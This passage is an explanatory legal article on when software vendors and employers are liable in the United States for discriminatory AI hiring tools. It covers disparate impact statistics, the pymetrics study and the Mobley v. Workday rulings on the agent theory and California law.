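# Liability of Vendors and Employers for Discriminatory AI Hiring Tools in the United States

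## How discrimination law applies to screening software

Many employers in the United States use software to score, rank, recommend or reject job applicants. These screening tools sort applications before a person reads them, and a person never reads some of them. Employers often get a tool from a vendor, the company that makes or supplies it, and one vendor may serve many employers. If the tool rejects women more often than men, or Black applicants more often than white ones, a rejected applicant might sue the employer, the vendor or both. Courts are still working out when vendors are liable. As of early December 2026, no court had found a screening vendor liable after a trial.

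Three federal statutes, all older than today's screening software, supply most of the discrimination law that applies to it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects people with disabilities. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces all three, and rejected applicants can also sue.

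### What a screening tool does to an application

Screening usually starts with knockout questions. The employer picks questions with a required answer, such as whether the applicant holds a nursing licence, and the system drops anyone who gives a different answer. Other tools compare the résumé with the job posting and produce a match score, or derive a score from a test, a recorded interview or a game. The employer may see the scores as a ranked list or as a label such as "recommend". The employer may also set a cut-off score below which the system automatically sends rejections.

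Screening tools leave different amounts of room for human judgment. A knockout question or automatic cut-off can remove an application without anyone looking at it. If the software labels applicants, the recruiter can overrule the label. A ranking rejects no one outright, but a recruiter who starts at the top and fills the interview slots by the fortieth name has in effect rejected everyone below without reading their applications.

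*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such tool, using records provided by its vendor, pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the form the paper analyses, a score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". Some clients preferred results in three colours or five tiers.

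On average, the tool did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for hiring staff to read. That assumption is reasonable, but the data show only what the tool recommended, not what hiring managers then did. Low scores are less final where there are fewer applications. Earlier work that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that employers shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time. Whether a poor score ended an application is therefore a question of fact, which a plaintiff may have to prove employer by employer.

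The division of work in the pymetrics arrangement also makes it hard to assign blame. The vendor designed the games and trained the model, while the employer's main influence was choosing which of its employees would serve as examples of success.

### Whom Title VII covers

Title VII does not reach everyone who has a hand in hiring. The text that the EEOC publishes as *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* puts duties on a closed list of parties:

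- employers, meaning businesses with fifteen or more employees in each of twenty or more weeks of the current or preceding year, "and any agent of such a person";
- employment agencies, meaning anyone who regularly undertakes, paid or unpaid, to procure employees for an employer or job opportunities for workers, and their agents;
- labour unions and their agents;
- joint labour-management committees that control apprenticeships or other training.

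The law does not list software vendors by name among the parties it covers. A vendor is an employer to its own staff, but someone who applies to a bank through the vendor's software is not asking the vendor for a job. The definition of an employment agency fits a recruiter or staffing firm more easily than a company that sorts people who have already applied. The remaining category is "agent", which in law means a person or company that acts on another's behalf and subject to its control. The main dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case, is whether a vendor can be an employer's agent when its software does the sorting.

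According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), employers bear ultimate legal responsibility for their hiring decisions under Title VII, and using a vendor's software to make them does not change that. Whether the vendor is also liable is less settled. If a vendor counts as an employer's agent, it is an "employer" under the statute, and a plaintiff can bring the same two kinds of claim against it as against any other employer.

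### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A tool programmed to reject women would be a clear example. Under Title VII, a plaintiff establishes liability by showing that the trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also played a part, and the defendant cannot use business necessity as a defense.

The rule against intentional discrimination also limits how anyone may fix a screening tool that produces very different results for different groups. Title VII forbids a defendant to adjust scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, to use different cut-offs for different groups, or to alter the results in any other way on those grounds. A vendor therefore cannot lower the passing score for Black applicants to equalise pass rates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the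 U.S. Supreme Court also held that the city of New Haven violated Title VII by throwing out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did much better than Black ones.

The law is less settled on changing a model before anyone takes the test than on adjusting scores afterward. Vendors commonly change models this way. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model it produced, and outside researchers who inspected seven of the models found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The ban on score adjustment does not mention training a model, and one can argue that a model trained this way applies the same standard to every applicant. One can also argue that a designer who considers results by race when choosing a model has taken race into account.

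### Disparate impact in three steps

Disparate impact is liability for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without a job-related justification, even if no one intended to discriminate. Most complaints about screening tools fit this theory, since a model can unintentionally disadvantage a group without ever receiving the applicant's race or sex as an input. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), which it has since withdrawn, the EEOC took the view that ordinary Title VII rules apply to such software. The rules remain in the statute, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), and proof under them has three steps.

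The plaintiff must first identify "a particular employment practice" that the defendant uses and show that it causes a disparity. Pointing to a workforce with few women is not enough. If an employer uses knockout questions, a match score and interviews in succession, the plaintiff must show the effect of each element they challenge. Title VII makes an exception if the elements "are not capable of separation for analysis", in which case the whole process counts as one practice. An applicant who knows only that a rejection arrived at two in the morning will have difficulty identifying the practice or showing its effect.

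If the plaintiff succeeds, the burden moves to the defendant, who must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The usual evidence is a validity study. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 and are among the EEOC's regulations (EEOC, 2024), accept studies showing that scores correlate with job performance, that the test's content represents the work, or that the test measures a characteristic important to doing the work well. The Guidelines also caution that evidence good enough to support a tool as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to support using it to rank candidates. Pymetrics trains its models to tell a firm's current employees from other people, but what those employees have in common may not be what makes them good at the job, so validity needs a separate study. Bommasani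 and colleagues did not test whether the pymetrics games predict job performance.

Even if the defendant proves all this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the defendant refuses to adopt it. Finding a better alternative to a paper test meant commissioning a new test, but with software it may mean retraining the model under a constraint. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* suggests that the ready availability of such techniques might in effect create a legal duty to use them. Employers who license their tools may have no power to change the model, so it is unclear how they could adopt the alternative.

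Age and disability claims follow different rules. Under the ADEA, the defendant need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This standard is easier to meet than business necessity, and the plaintiff cannot defeat the defence merely by pointing to a less harmful alternative. The ADA bars tests and other selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, a person with a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant whose hand tremor ruins their score on a timed game could bring this claim without statistics about other applicants.

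### Measuring a disparity

Statistics do matter for race and sex. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's required bias audits also use a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

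The rule takes no account of how many people applied. For that one needs a test of statistical significance, which compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce. The usual version, which Bommasani and colleagues also apply, is

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where *s* stands for the two selection rates, *n* for the numbers of applicants and *p* for the selection rate of both groups together. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by luck if the tool treated both groups alike. Luck alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty. Three invented tools show how the ratio and the test can part company.

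| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 48,000 of 100,000 | 0.96 | 8.9 |

With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the four-fifths rule and the test of statistical significance agree. The tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, a ratio of 0.70, and the nine-point gap is far larger than chance would plausibly explain because the standard error is just under two percentage points. With ten applicants of each sex, the ratio is slightly worse, but the gap is only ten points and the standard error is 19. If the tool had advanced one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 1. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, the ratio comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, but chance is not a believable explanation for the gap. If women had advanced at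 the men's rate, 2,000 more of them would have gone forward.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, smaller gaps may still amount to adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines let agencies consider the procedure's results over a longer period, or its results when others used it in the same way in similar circumstances. For a screening tool, the vendor may hold the results from other employers, since it can have data from dozens of customers while each customer sees only its own.

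The First Circuit considered a test very like the third tool in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which Black plaintiffs, most of them former police officers, challenged a hair test for drugs. Quimbee's case brief reports that over 99% of white people and over 98% of Black people tested negative, an impact ratio of about 0.99. Both sides nonetheless accepted that the gap came to 7.148 standard deviations. The city argued that so small a difference had no practical importance, but the court disagreed and held that the plaintiffs had proved the first step of a disparate impact case beyond reasonable dispute. Judges still differ over whether a disparity must be large as well as statistically significant. In 1993, the Fifth Circuit dismissed a 4.5% difference in selection rates as trivial.

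The choice of which applicants to count can matter as much as the choice of test. Across all the pymetrics data, the tool recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Under the Guidelines, however, selection rates are compared job by job. Bommasani and colleagues made that comparison and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. Those positions had received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. The 10.6% figure is cautious because it includes a correction for running hundreds of tests at once; without the correction, it would be 17.6%. It also counts only positions with both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference, so it would exclude a job that resembled the Boston case.

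Violating the four-fifths rule is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. The Boston plaintiffs got past the first step with a ratio near 1, while a ratio of 0.67 among twenty applicants proves very little. Even a large and certain gap only shifts the burden to the defendant, who may then justify the practice. The rule also does not formally cover age claims, which the EEOC text excludes from the Guidelines. The EEOC put the Guidelines on its 2026 list of rules to rescind, but National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that disparate impact liability would survive the repeal because it is statutory.

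Technical papers often give the four-fifths rule more weight than this. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States, while *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) rejects that view in its title. Vendors have reason to like a single number, since they can build it into a model as a constraint, and *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* suggests that they may do so because their customers fear lawsuits. An employer that buys a tool tuned to stay above 0.8 has probably made a federal investigation less likely, but staying above that threshold is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

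## Mobley v. Workday: whether a software vendor is an employer's agent

Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in the leading case on vendor liability, is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service since 2010. According to Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, he lost an IT job in 2017 and began applying for others. He sent more than 100 applications to employers that use Workday, which sells human resources software by subscription. By his account, none succeeded.

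Judge Rita F. Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) describes how these applications usually went. Mobley saw a vacancy on a site such as LinkedIn and followed a link to a Workday page within the employer's website. There he created an account and entered his work history or uploaded a résumé, which gave his college and graduation year, 1995. Many positions also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. Mobley alleges that people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on these tests. The complaint also mentions "pymetrics", apparently the game-based test described above.

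While working for Hewlett Packard Enterprise as a contractor, Mobley applied for a job there whose qualifications, he alleges, mirrored those of the job he was already doing. He received a rejection the next month. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

Mobley first went to the EEOC, which closed the matter in November 2022 and gave him notice of his right to sue, according to *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, 2024). In February 2023 he sued Workday and did not name any employer. That made sense on his facts, because a suit against Unum would have rested on one failed application, which is weak evidence of discrimination. Workday, by contrast, was what Judge Lin called the "common denominator" of all his rejections. She compared his record to that of a hundred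 qualified applicants with his characteristics who all failed at the same company. But because he sued only the vendor, Mobley had to show that the discrimination statutes cover a company that never had a job to offer him.

The rulings on that question all came on motions to dismiss, in which the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they add up to a plausible claim. The lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" Workday denied Mobley's allegations in August 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, and no court has found that its software discriminated against him or anyone else.

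### Three ways to bring a vendor under the statutes

Mobley's first complaint treated Workday as an employment agency, a business that procures employees or jobs. Judge Lin dismissed the complaint on 19 January 2024. She found few details about how Mobley had applied and nothing to show that Workday helped to recruit or select anyone, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports. She also could not tell whether the tools screened applicants by the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mix of the two. She gave Mobley a month to amend the complaint and allowed him to add two theories he had raised in later arguments, that Workday was an agent of the employers or an "indirect employer".

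The amended complaint put forward all three theories, and the July 2024 order dealt with each differently. Judge Lin rejected the employment agency theory again, this time without permission to amend. She held that procuring employees means finding them, which is different from sorting people who have already applied. Mobley had found every vacancy himself and dealt with Workday only after deciding to apply, so Workday had neither brought jobs to his attention nor looked for him on an employer's behalf. She was not persuaded by the EEOC's friend-of-the-court brief, which, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, argued among other things that Workday's tools do the same screening and referral work as a traditional agency.

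An indirect employer is an organisation that can block someone's access to a job with another employer. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, Mobley alleged that Workday could "interfere" with an applicant's relationship with the employer and exert "peculiar control" over it. Ninth Circuit decisions have recognised indirect-employer liability. Judge Lin did not decide whether it applies to Workday because she had already accepted the agent theory. Mobley could presumably return to this argument if a higher court rejected the agent theory.

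### The July 2024 reasoning

The agent theory rests on the definitions of "employer" in Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA, all of which include the words "any agent". The statutes forbid employers to refuse to hire people on protected grounds, so Judge Lin reasoned that the prohibition binds agents directly.

Workday objected that this would make the separate category of employment agency redundant. Judge Lin replied that the two categories cover different work. An employment agency finds candidates for employers, and it breaks the law if it refuses to refer someone because of a protected characteristic. An agent takes over something the employer would ordinarily do itself, such as hiring, firing or setting pay. A company can be one without being the other, and on Mobley's allegations Workday was an agent but not an employment agency.

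She then had to decide which kinds of delegated work make a company an agent. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had already said in *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984) that a third party becomes an "employer" when an employer gives it control of traditional rights such as hiring or firing. Rejecting applicants is plainly one of those rights, since refusing to hire is the first practice that Title VII prohibits.

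Judge Lin relied on the complaint's allegations to decide whether Workday's customers had plausibly handed over that work. According to the complaint, Workday's website advertised that the software could shorten hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and Mobley received rejections at hours when few recruiters are working. Judge Lin inferred that the software was plausibly "participating in the decision-making process" and was not "simply implementing in a rote way" the criteria that employers had set.

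She illustrated the difference with a spreadsheet. Suppose an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and filters out everyone over forty. The employer has discriminated, but the company that made the spreadsheet program is not its agent, because the program played no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the provider of the email service that delivers the rejections. Many software vendors therefore fall outside the theory, but Workday falls within it if the allegations are true, because its tools use machine learning to recommend some applicants and reject others.

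Judge Lin found it irrelevant that Workday used software instead of people. The statutes do not distinguish between the two, and earlier courts had considered which function the employer delegated rather than how the delegate performed it. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association* (1982), the Second Circuit held an outside administrator liable for calculating retirement benefits from mortality tables that led to higher payments to men. Judge Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

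At the hearing she had also asked Workday's counsel about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Counsel agreed that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. It seemed to her that, without liability for agents, no one would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case, and she described this as the gap that the word "agent" exists to close.

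The hypothetical carries less weight in Mobley's own case because it concerns disparate treatment, and Judge Lin dismissed his disparate treatment claims in the same order. He had alleged at most that Workday knew of its tools' effects, and in the Ninth Circuit awareness of a bad effect does not amount to intent. She left him free to seek to revive those claims if discovery turned up proof of intent. His disparate impact claims survived. An employer's ignorance is no defence to such claims, so an applicant harmed by a biased tool could already sue the employer that used it. The argument about the text still stands because the definition of "employer" is the same for both kinds of claim, but the argument about the gap mostly concerns claims that Mobley no longer had.

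Judge Lin found that the complaint adequately alleged all three elements of a disparate impact claim. The first was a specific practice, the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. Workday pointed out that its tools vary from customer to customer, but she thought it plausible that they share a discriminatory component, because employers in many industries had rejected Mobley. His failure to get any of the jobs he was allegedly qualified for suggested a disparity, and the timing of the rejection emails suggested that the software caused it. These inferences were enough for the claim to proceed, but Mobley still has to prove each of them.

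### Miller and the older cases

The main precedent against the agent theory is *Miller v. Maxwell's International Inc.*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Lin. Phyllis Miller sued the chief executive, two general managers and three lower-level employees connected with the restaurant Maxwell's Plum for sex and age discrimination, having already settled with the corporate owner. She argued that, as agents of her employer, they were employers too. The court disagreed. Judge Wiggins (1993) adopted the trial judge's view that the purpose of the agent provision was "to incorporate respondeat superior liability into the statute". Respondeat superior is the rule that an employer is liable for the wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work. On this reading, the words "any agent" make the employer liable for its agents' conduct but do not make the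 agents themselves liable.

Workday made this argument for the first time at the hearing in May 2024. Judge Lin held that it came too late, since Workday's briefs had disputed only whether Mobley had alleged enough to make it an agent. She also rejected it on the merits. The majority in *Miller* had given two reasons for not holding individual employees liable. Congress exempted small employers to protect them from the cost of litigation, so it is very unlikely to have meant to make individual managers liable. And an employer that has paid damages will soon correct the employee who caused them, so holding the employee liable too adds nothing. Neither reason applies to Workday, a large company that its customers do not closely supervise.

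That answers the reasons given in *Miller* but not its sentence about the provision's purpose, which is not limited to individuals. If the clause only makes employers liable for their agents' acts, under respondeat superior, then it no more makes a software company liable than a restaurant manager. A later Ninth Circuit panel could say that the earlier judges had only individuals in mind, since only individuals were before them. Judge Wiggins conceded that the opposite reading of the clause was "not without merit", and Judge Fletcher, dissenting in part, complained that the majority's language was too broad. The question remains open. In July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal to the Ninth Circuit before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* page. That appeal would have raised a different question, about the age discrimination statute.

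Appeals courts elsewhere have been more receptive. Besides *Williams* and *Spirt*, Judge Lin relied on *Carparts Distribution Center v. Automotive Wholesaler's Association of New England* (1994), where the First Circuit applied the same idea to a health plan. She also cited a footnote in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), where the Supreme Court said that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by handing discriminatory programs to "corporate shells", because Title VII applies to any agent of an employer.

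These authorities establish that an outside organisation can be liable for employment functions it runs for someone else, which goes well beyond what *Miller* seems to allow. They are less helpful on software, because none involved a product that hundreds of customers set up for themselves and can overrule. *Spirt* and *Carparts* concerned bodies that ran benefit plans, and *Williams* concerned a public personnel board. The *Manhart* footnote warns employers who try to shed their duties, but the Justices did not settle there when the agent itself is liable.

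### Loper Bright and the common law of agency

A newer objection concerns the EEOC's support for Mobley. In June 2024, two weeks before Judge Lin's order, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had for forty years accepted a federal regulator's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the statute's "single, best meaning" themselves. If the agent theory had depended on the EEOC's view of Title VII, the decision would have removed its legal basis.

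The most convincing argument in Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on the Stanford Law Review's website, is that Judge Lin's July 2024 reading never depended on deference to the EEOC. She based it on the words of the statutes and on earlier cases, so *Loper Bright* did not remove any of its support. Workday has used *Loper Bright* on another point. It argued that the ADEA does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, bring disparate impact claims, and that an earlier ruling in the applicants' favour had relied on *Chevron*. Judge Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported, holding that the end of *Chevron* had not disturbed the earlier ruling.

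Chang then offers the agent theory a new foundation. Congress never defined "agent". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning, courts should presume that it meant that meaning. For agency, the usual statement of the common law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a treatise by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 1.01 of the Restatement makes someone an agent if four conditions hold:

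1. the principal (here the employer) shows that it wants the other party to act for it;
2. the other party acts on the principal's behalf;
3. it acts subject to the principal's control;
4. it agrees to do so, or simply does the work.

Under the stricter test in section 7.07, an agent is also an employee if the principal can dictate how the agent does the job (its "manner and means"), whether or not the principal uses that power. The principal is usually liable for an employee's wrongs. Chang points out that Mobley does not need to meet this test because he is not trying to hold the employers liable for Workday's acts. If Workday is an agent under section 1.01, Title VII itself makes it an employer.

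Three of the four conditions are easy to meet, and the dispute is over the fourth, control. An employer that signs a contract with Workday and uploads its vacancies has shown that it wants Workday to screen applicants, the screening serves the employer's hiring, and Workday does the work.

### Control over a tool the employer cannot inspect

An employer typically cannot see how a vendor's model weighs a résumé or supervise the model as it runs. If an agent is someone who acts under another's control, Workday looks more like an independent supplier than an employer's agent.

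Judge Lin did not require Mobley to show that Workday's customers controlled it, and where she discussed control, its absence counted in his favour. She distinguished *Miller* partly because Mobley had not described Workday as under the "tight control" of its customers, so suing Workday would not merely duplicate a suit against them. The distinction works, but it would be awkward for Mobley if he later had to prove that the customers controlled Workday.

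Chang replies that agency at common law depends on whether the principal has a right of control, even if the principal never uses it. According to the comments to section 1.01, a person may be an agent even though the principal has no right to control the agent's "exercise of professional judgment". A lawyer, for example, is the client's agent, although the client cannot dictate the lawyer's legal opinion. The Tenth Circuit has described the control needed for agency, as opposed to employment, as minimal. Chang also argues that employers that use Workday keep control because they can end the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results and override individual decisions.

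This is the weakest part of the essay. Some of those powers belong to any customer of any service. A restaurant can cancel its laundry contract and send back a badly ironed tablecloth, but that does not make the laundry its agent. Section 1.01's comments, including one that Chang cites, call for a more specific right to give the agent interim instructions after the relationship begins. Being able to disable a feature is not obviously the same as being able to tell Workday to stop marking applicants down for gaps in employment. Whether customers can give that instruction depends on their contracts and on how the product works, neither of which the essay examines.

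Chang's own term for the problem, "Functional Control Inversion", does not solve it either. The term describes an employer that keeps formal power over the vendor while the software makes the individual decisions. Chang also writes that in such cases the principal "has surrendered substantive screening", which fairly states the objection, and the term does not show that the employer keeps enough control. Chang says the term is a label for reasoning already present in Judge Lin's order, not a new doctrine. But the order cites neither the Restatement nor *Darden*, so it is hard to credit it with an answer to a question about the Restatement.

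Some of the essay's other support is also weaker than it looks. Chang finds "strong evidence" in the agreement of three independent drafters: Judge Lin, the lawyers who wrote Mobley's latest complaint, and the California officials who wrote regulations on automated hiring in 2025. But the complaint and the regulations both came after Lin's order, and Chang says the regulations follow it almost word for word. Two of the Ninth Circuit cases that Chang cites for a tradition of extending Title VII beyond the direct employer concern successor companies, which take over another business's obligations. Those cases have little bearing on agents.

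*Darden*, too, may help Mobley only in part. The case concerned who counts as an "employee" under the federal pensions statute, and the Court adopted a common-law test that centers on the right to control how the work is done. Judge Lin's test requires only that the employer delegated a traditional function, and she supported it by reading the discrimination statutes broadly in light of their purpose. If the common law governs, as Chang urges, *Loper Bright* does not threaten Mobley's theory, but he must prove control. If delegation alone is enough, he does not have to prove control, but he depends on a line of appeals court decisions that the Ninth Circuit has not adopted for outside companies. Judge Lin did not have to choose between the tests on a motion to dismiss, but a court probably will before the case is over.

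### Who makes the decision

Workday says it does not reject applicants. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes," a spokesperson told HR Dive in June 2026, adding that the tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications. If the evidence supports this, Workday is closer to the spreadsheet in Judge Lin's example.

A rejection email sent at 1:50 a.m. is decent evidence that no human read the application, but it does not show whose criteria the software applied. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a commentary in the Employee Relations Law Journal, observes that a quick rejection is just as consistent with an employer's own knockout criteria. If Unum had required a particular licence that Mobley lacked, the software could have rejected him within the hour by applying Unum's rule exactly as written. On Judge Lin's reasoning, implementing criteria "in a rote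 way" like this would not make Workday an agent. At the motion to dismiss stage, a plausible reading in Mobley's favour was enough, but a jury would need to see how Unum had configured the system.

It is harder to decide whether a vendor is an agent when its tool only makes recommendations. HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024, has features that score or rank applicants for recruiters, who then make the choice. Chang proposes a test based on how much weight the recommendation carries in practice. Under this test, the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendation, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. Plaintiffs could cite the vendor's own advertising, such as a claim that the product cuts recruiters' reading time by some large percentage, as evidence that recruiters rarely override it.

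This test is attractive because it follows what happens to applicants, but it makes a vendor's legal status depend on how its customers' staff use the software. The same software would make Workday an agent of a retailer whose hurried recruiters follow its rankings, but not of a hospital whose recruiters review applicants carefully, and Workday might learn this only in litigation. The shortlisting studies mentioned earlier found that recruiters do depart from rankings. Chang also argues that a human's final say does not undo agency when a biased recommendation drives the outcome, citing *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). That case concerned whether a biased supervisor's act could still be the cause of a dismissal that someone else ordered. It bears on causation, and a vendor can cause an employer's decision without being the employer's agent.

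The tension between the objection about control and the objection about customers' choices may matter more at trial than either objection alone. The more freely an employer can configure the tool, the stronger the evidence of control, but the more the software looks like a rote instrument of the employer's wishes. If employers can configure little, Workday takes a larger part in the decision but can argue that they do not control it. Mobley needs an arrangement in between, like that of an outside recruiter who uses independent judgment about candidates but still takes instructions from the client. Some vendors' arrangements may fit that description, including the pymetrics one, in which the employer chose the staff whom the model would learn from and the vendor did the rest. The evidence will have to show whether Workday's arrangements do too.

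### The claims under California law

California's main job discrimination statute, the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), gave Mobley another basis for suing Workday, which has its headquarters in the state. His first attempt to use it failed. In the amended complaint of 2024, he alleged that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination by its customers. That claim required him to allege that an employer discriminated against him, that Workday knew the employer's conduct broke the law, and that Workday gave substantial help. Mobley had not sued any employer, and his complaint did not accuse one of discriminating against him. Because it alleged only Workday's own conduct, Judge Lin dismissed the claim in July 2024, with permission to amend.

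By then a case brought by Kristina Raines had provided a more direct argument. She had been offered a job as a food service aide on condition that she pass a medical screening by U.S. Healthworks, an outside company. Its questionnaire asked about cancer, HIV, mental illness and many other matters unrelated to the job. When she declined to give the date of her last menstrual period, the examination ended and the employer withdrew the offer. The employer settled, but the claims against U.S. Healthworks remained. FEHA defines "employer" to include "any person acting as an agent of an employer, directly or indirectly", and the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether a business could be directly liable under that definition.

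In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, Justice Jenkins (2023) wrote for the court that the most natural reading of the definition of "employer" includes an employer's agent, and that federal cases on similar wording supported this. The court had earlier refused to hold individual supervisors liable, for much the same reasons as the judges in *Miller*, but Justice Jenkins explained that a company acting as an agent is different. It probably performs one narrow task for many clients, so it can afford legal advice on how to do that task lawfully. It can also bargain with the employer over who will bear the cost of a lawsuit, and its contract usually defines its role, which makes any fault easier to trace. These reasons apply fairly well to a screening vendor, although the case was about a clinic and a paper form.

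*Raines* covers only agents with at least five employees that carry out FEHA-regulated activities, "in appropriate circumstances". The California Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Minutes* (2023) record that the justices did not decide what significance, if any, the employer's control might have, so this difficulty in the federal theory is also unresolved under state law. *Raines* does not bind federal judges on the meaning of Title VII, but it gives them a considered reading of almost the same phrase.

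Mobley returned to FEHA in November 2025, when he asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of race, sex and age discrimination under the state law. Judge Lin dismissed those claims in March 2026 because the complaint did not connect the alleged wrongs to California, but she again allowed an amendment. The amended complaint alleged that Workday designed, maintained and controlled its tools from its California headquarters, and that the screening and rejection of applicants took place there. Judge Lin let the FEHA claims go ahead on 22 June 2026, in a ruling that Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

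Workday had argued that, as an alleged agent, it could be liable only if its customers were. Judge Lin, relying on *Raines*, held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activity. The aiding and abetting claim that failed in 2024 had required showing that an employer broke the law. The new claims do not, so Mobley's decision not to sue any employer was no longer an obstacle. Workday also argued that California law should not cover plaintiffs who live and apply for jobs elsewhere. At a hearing a week before the ruling, according to Law360, Judge Lin called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country. In the ruling, she held that applying California law to conduct in California is not extraterritorial, wherever the applicant lives.

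The same order allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who alleges that Workday's tools screened her out because of asthma and a history of cancer. The complaint suggests that software can infer ill health from medical leave or from patterns that look like treatment and recovery. Judge Lin struck two additions that went beyond what she had permitted: a claim by FaithLinh Rowe of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday was liable as an ordinary employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff.

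As in 2024, she was ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations, and Workday calls the claims false. If the Ninth Circuit decided that *Miller* protects companies as well as managers, the Title VII, ADEA and ADA claims that rest on the agent theory would fail, but the FEHA claims would remain. Workday could still contest those claims by arguing that it was never its customers' agent because they did not control it. The justices in *Raines* left that question open.

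## Mobley v. Workday: proving that the software screened people out

Even if Workday counts as its customers' agent, it is liable only for discrimination that the plaintiffs can prove. In 2024 Judge Lin let Mobley rely on inferences from the number and timing of his rejections. The parties have since turned to evidence of whom the software scored, what employers did with the scores, and whether older, Black, female or disabled applicants fared worse because of the scores. Employers hold much of that evidence, and the plaintiffs have not sued any of them.

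### The features in dispute

Employers subscribe to Workday Recruiting, which collects and processes job applications. Workday says that customers may turn each of its AI features on or off, or ignore it. The lawsuit has concerned four features.

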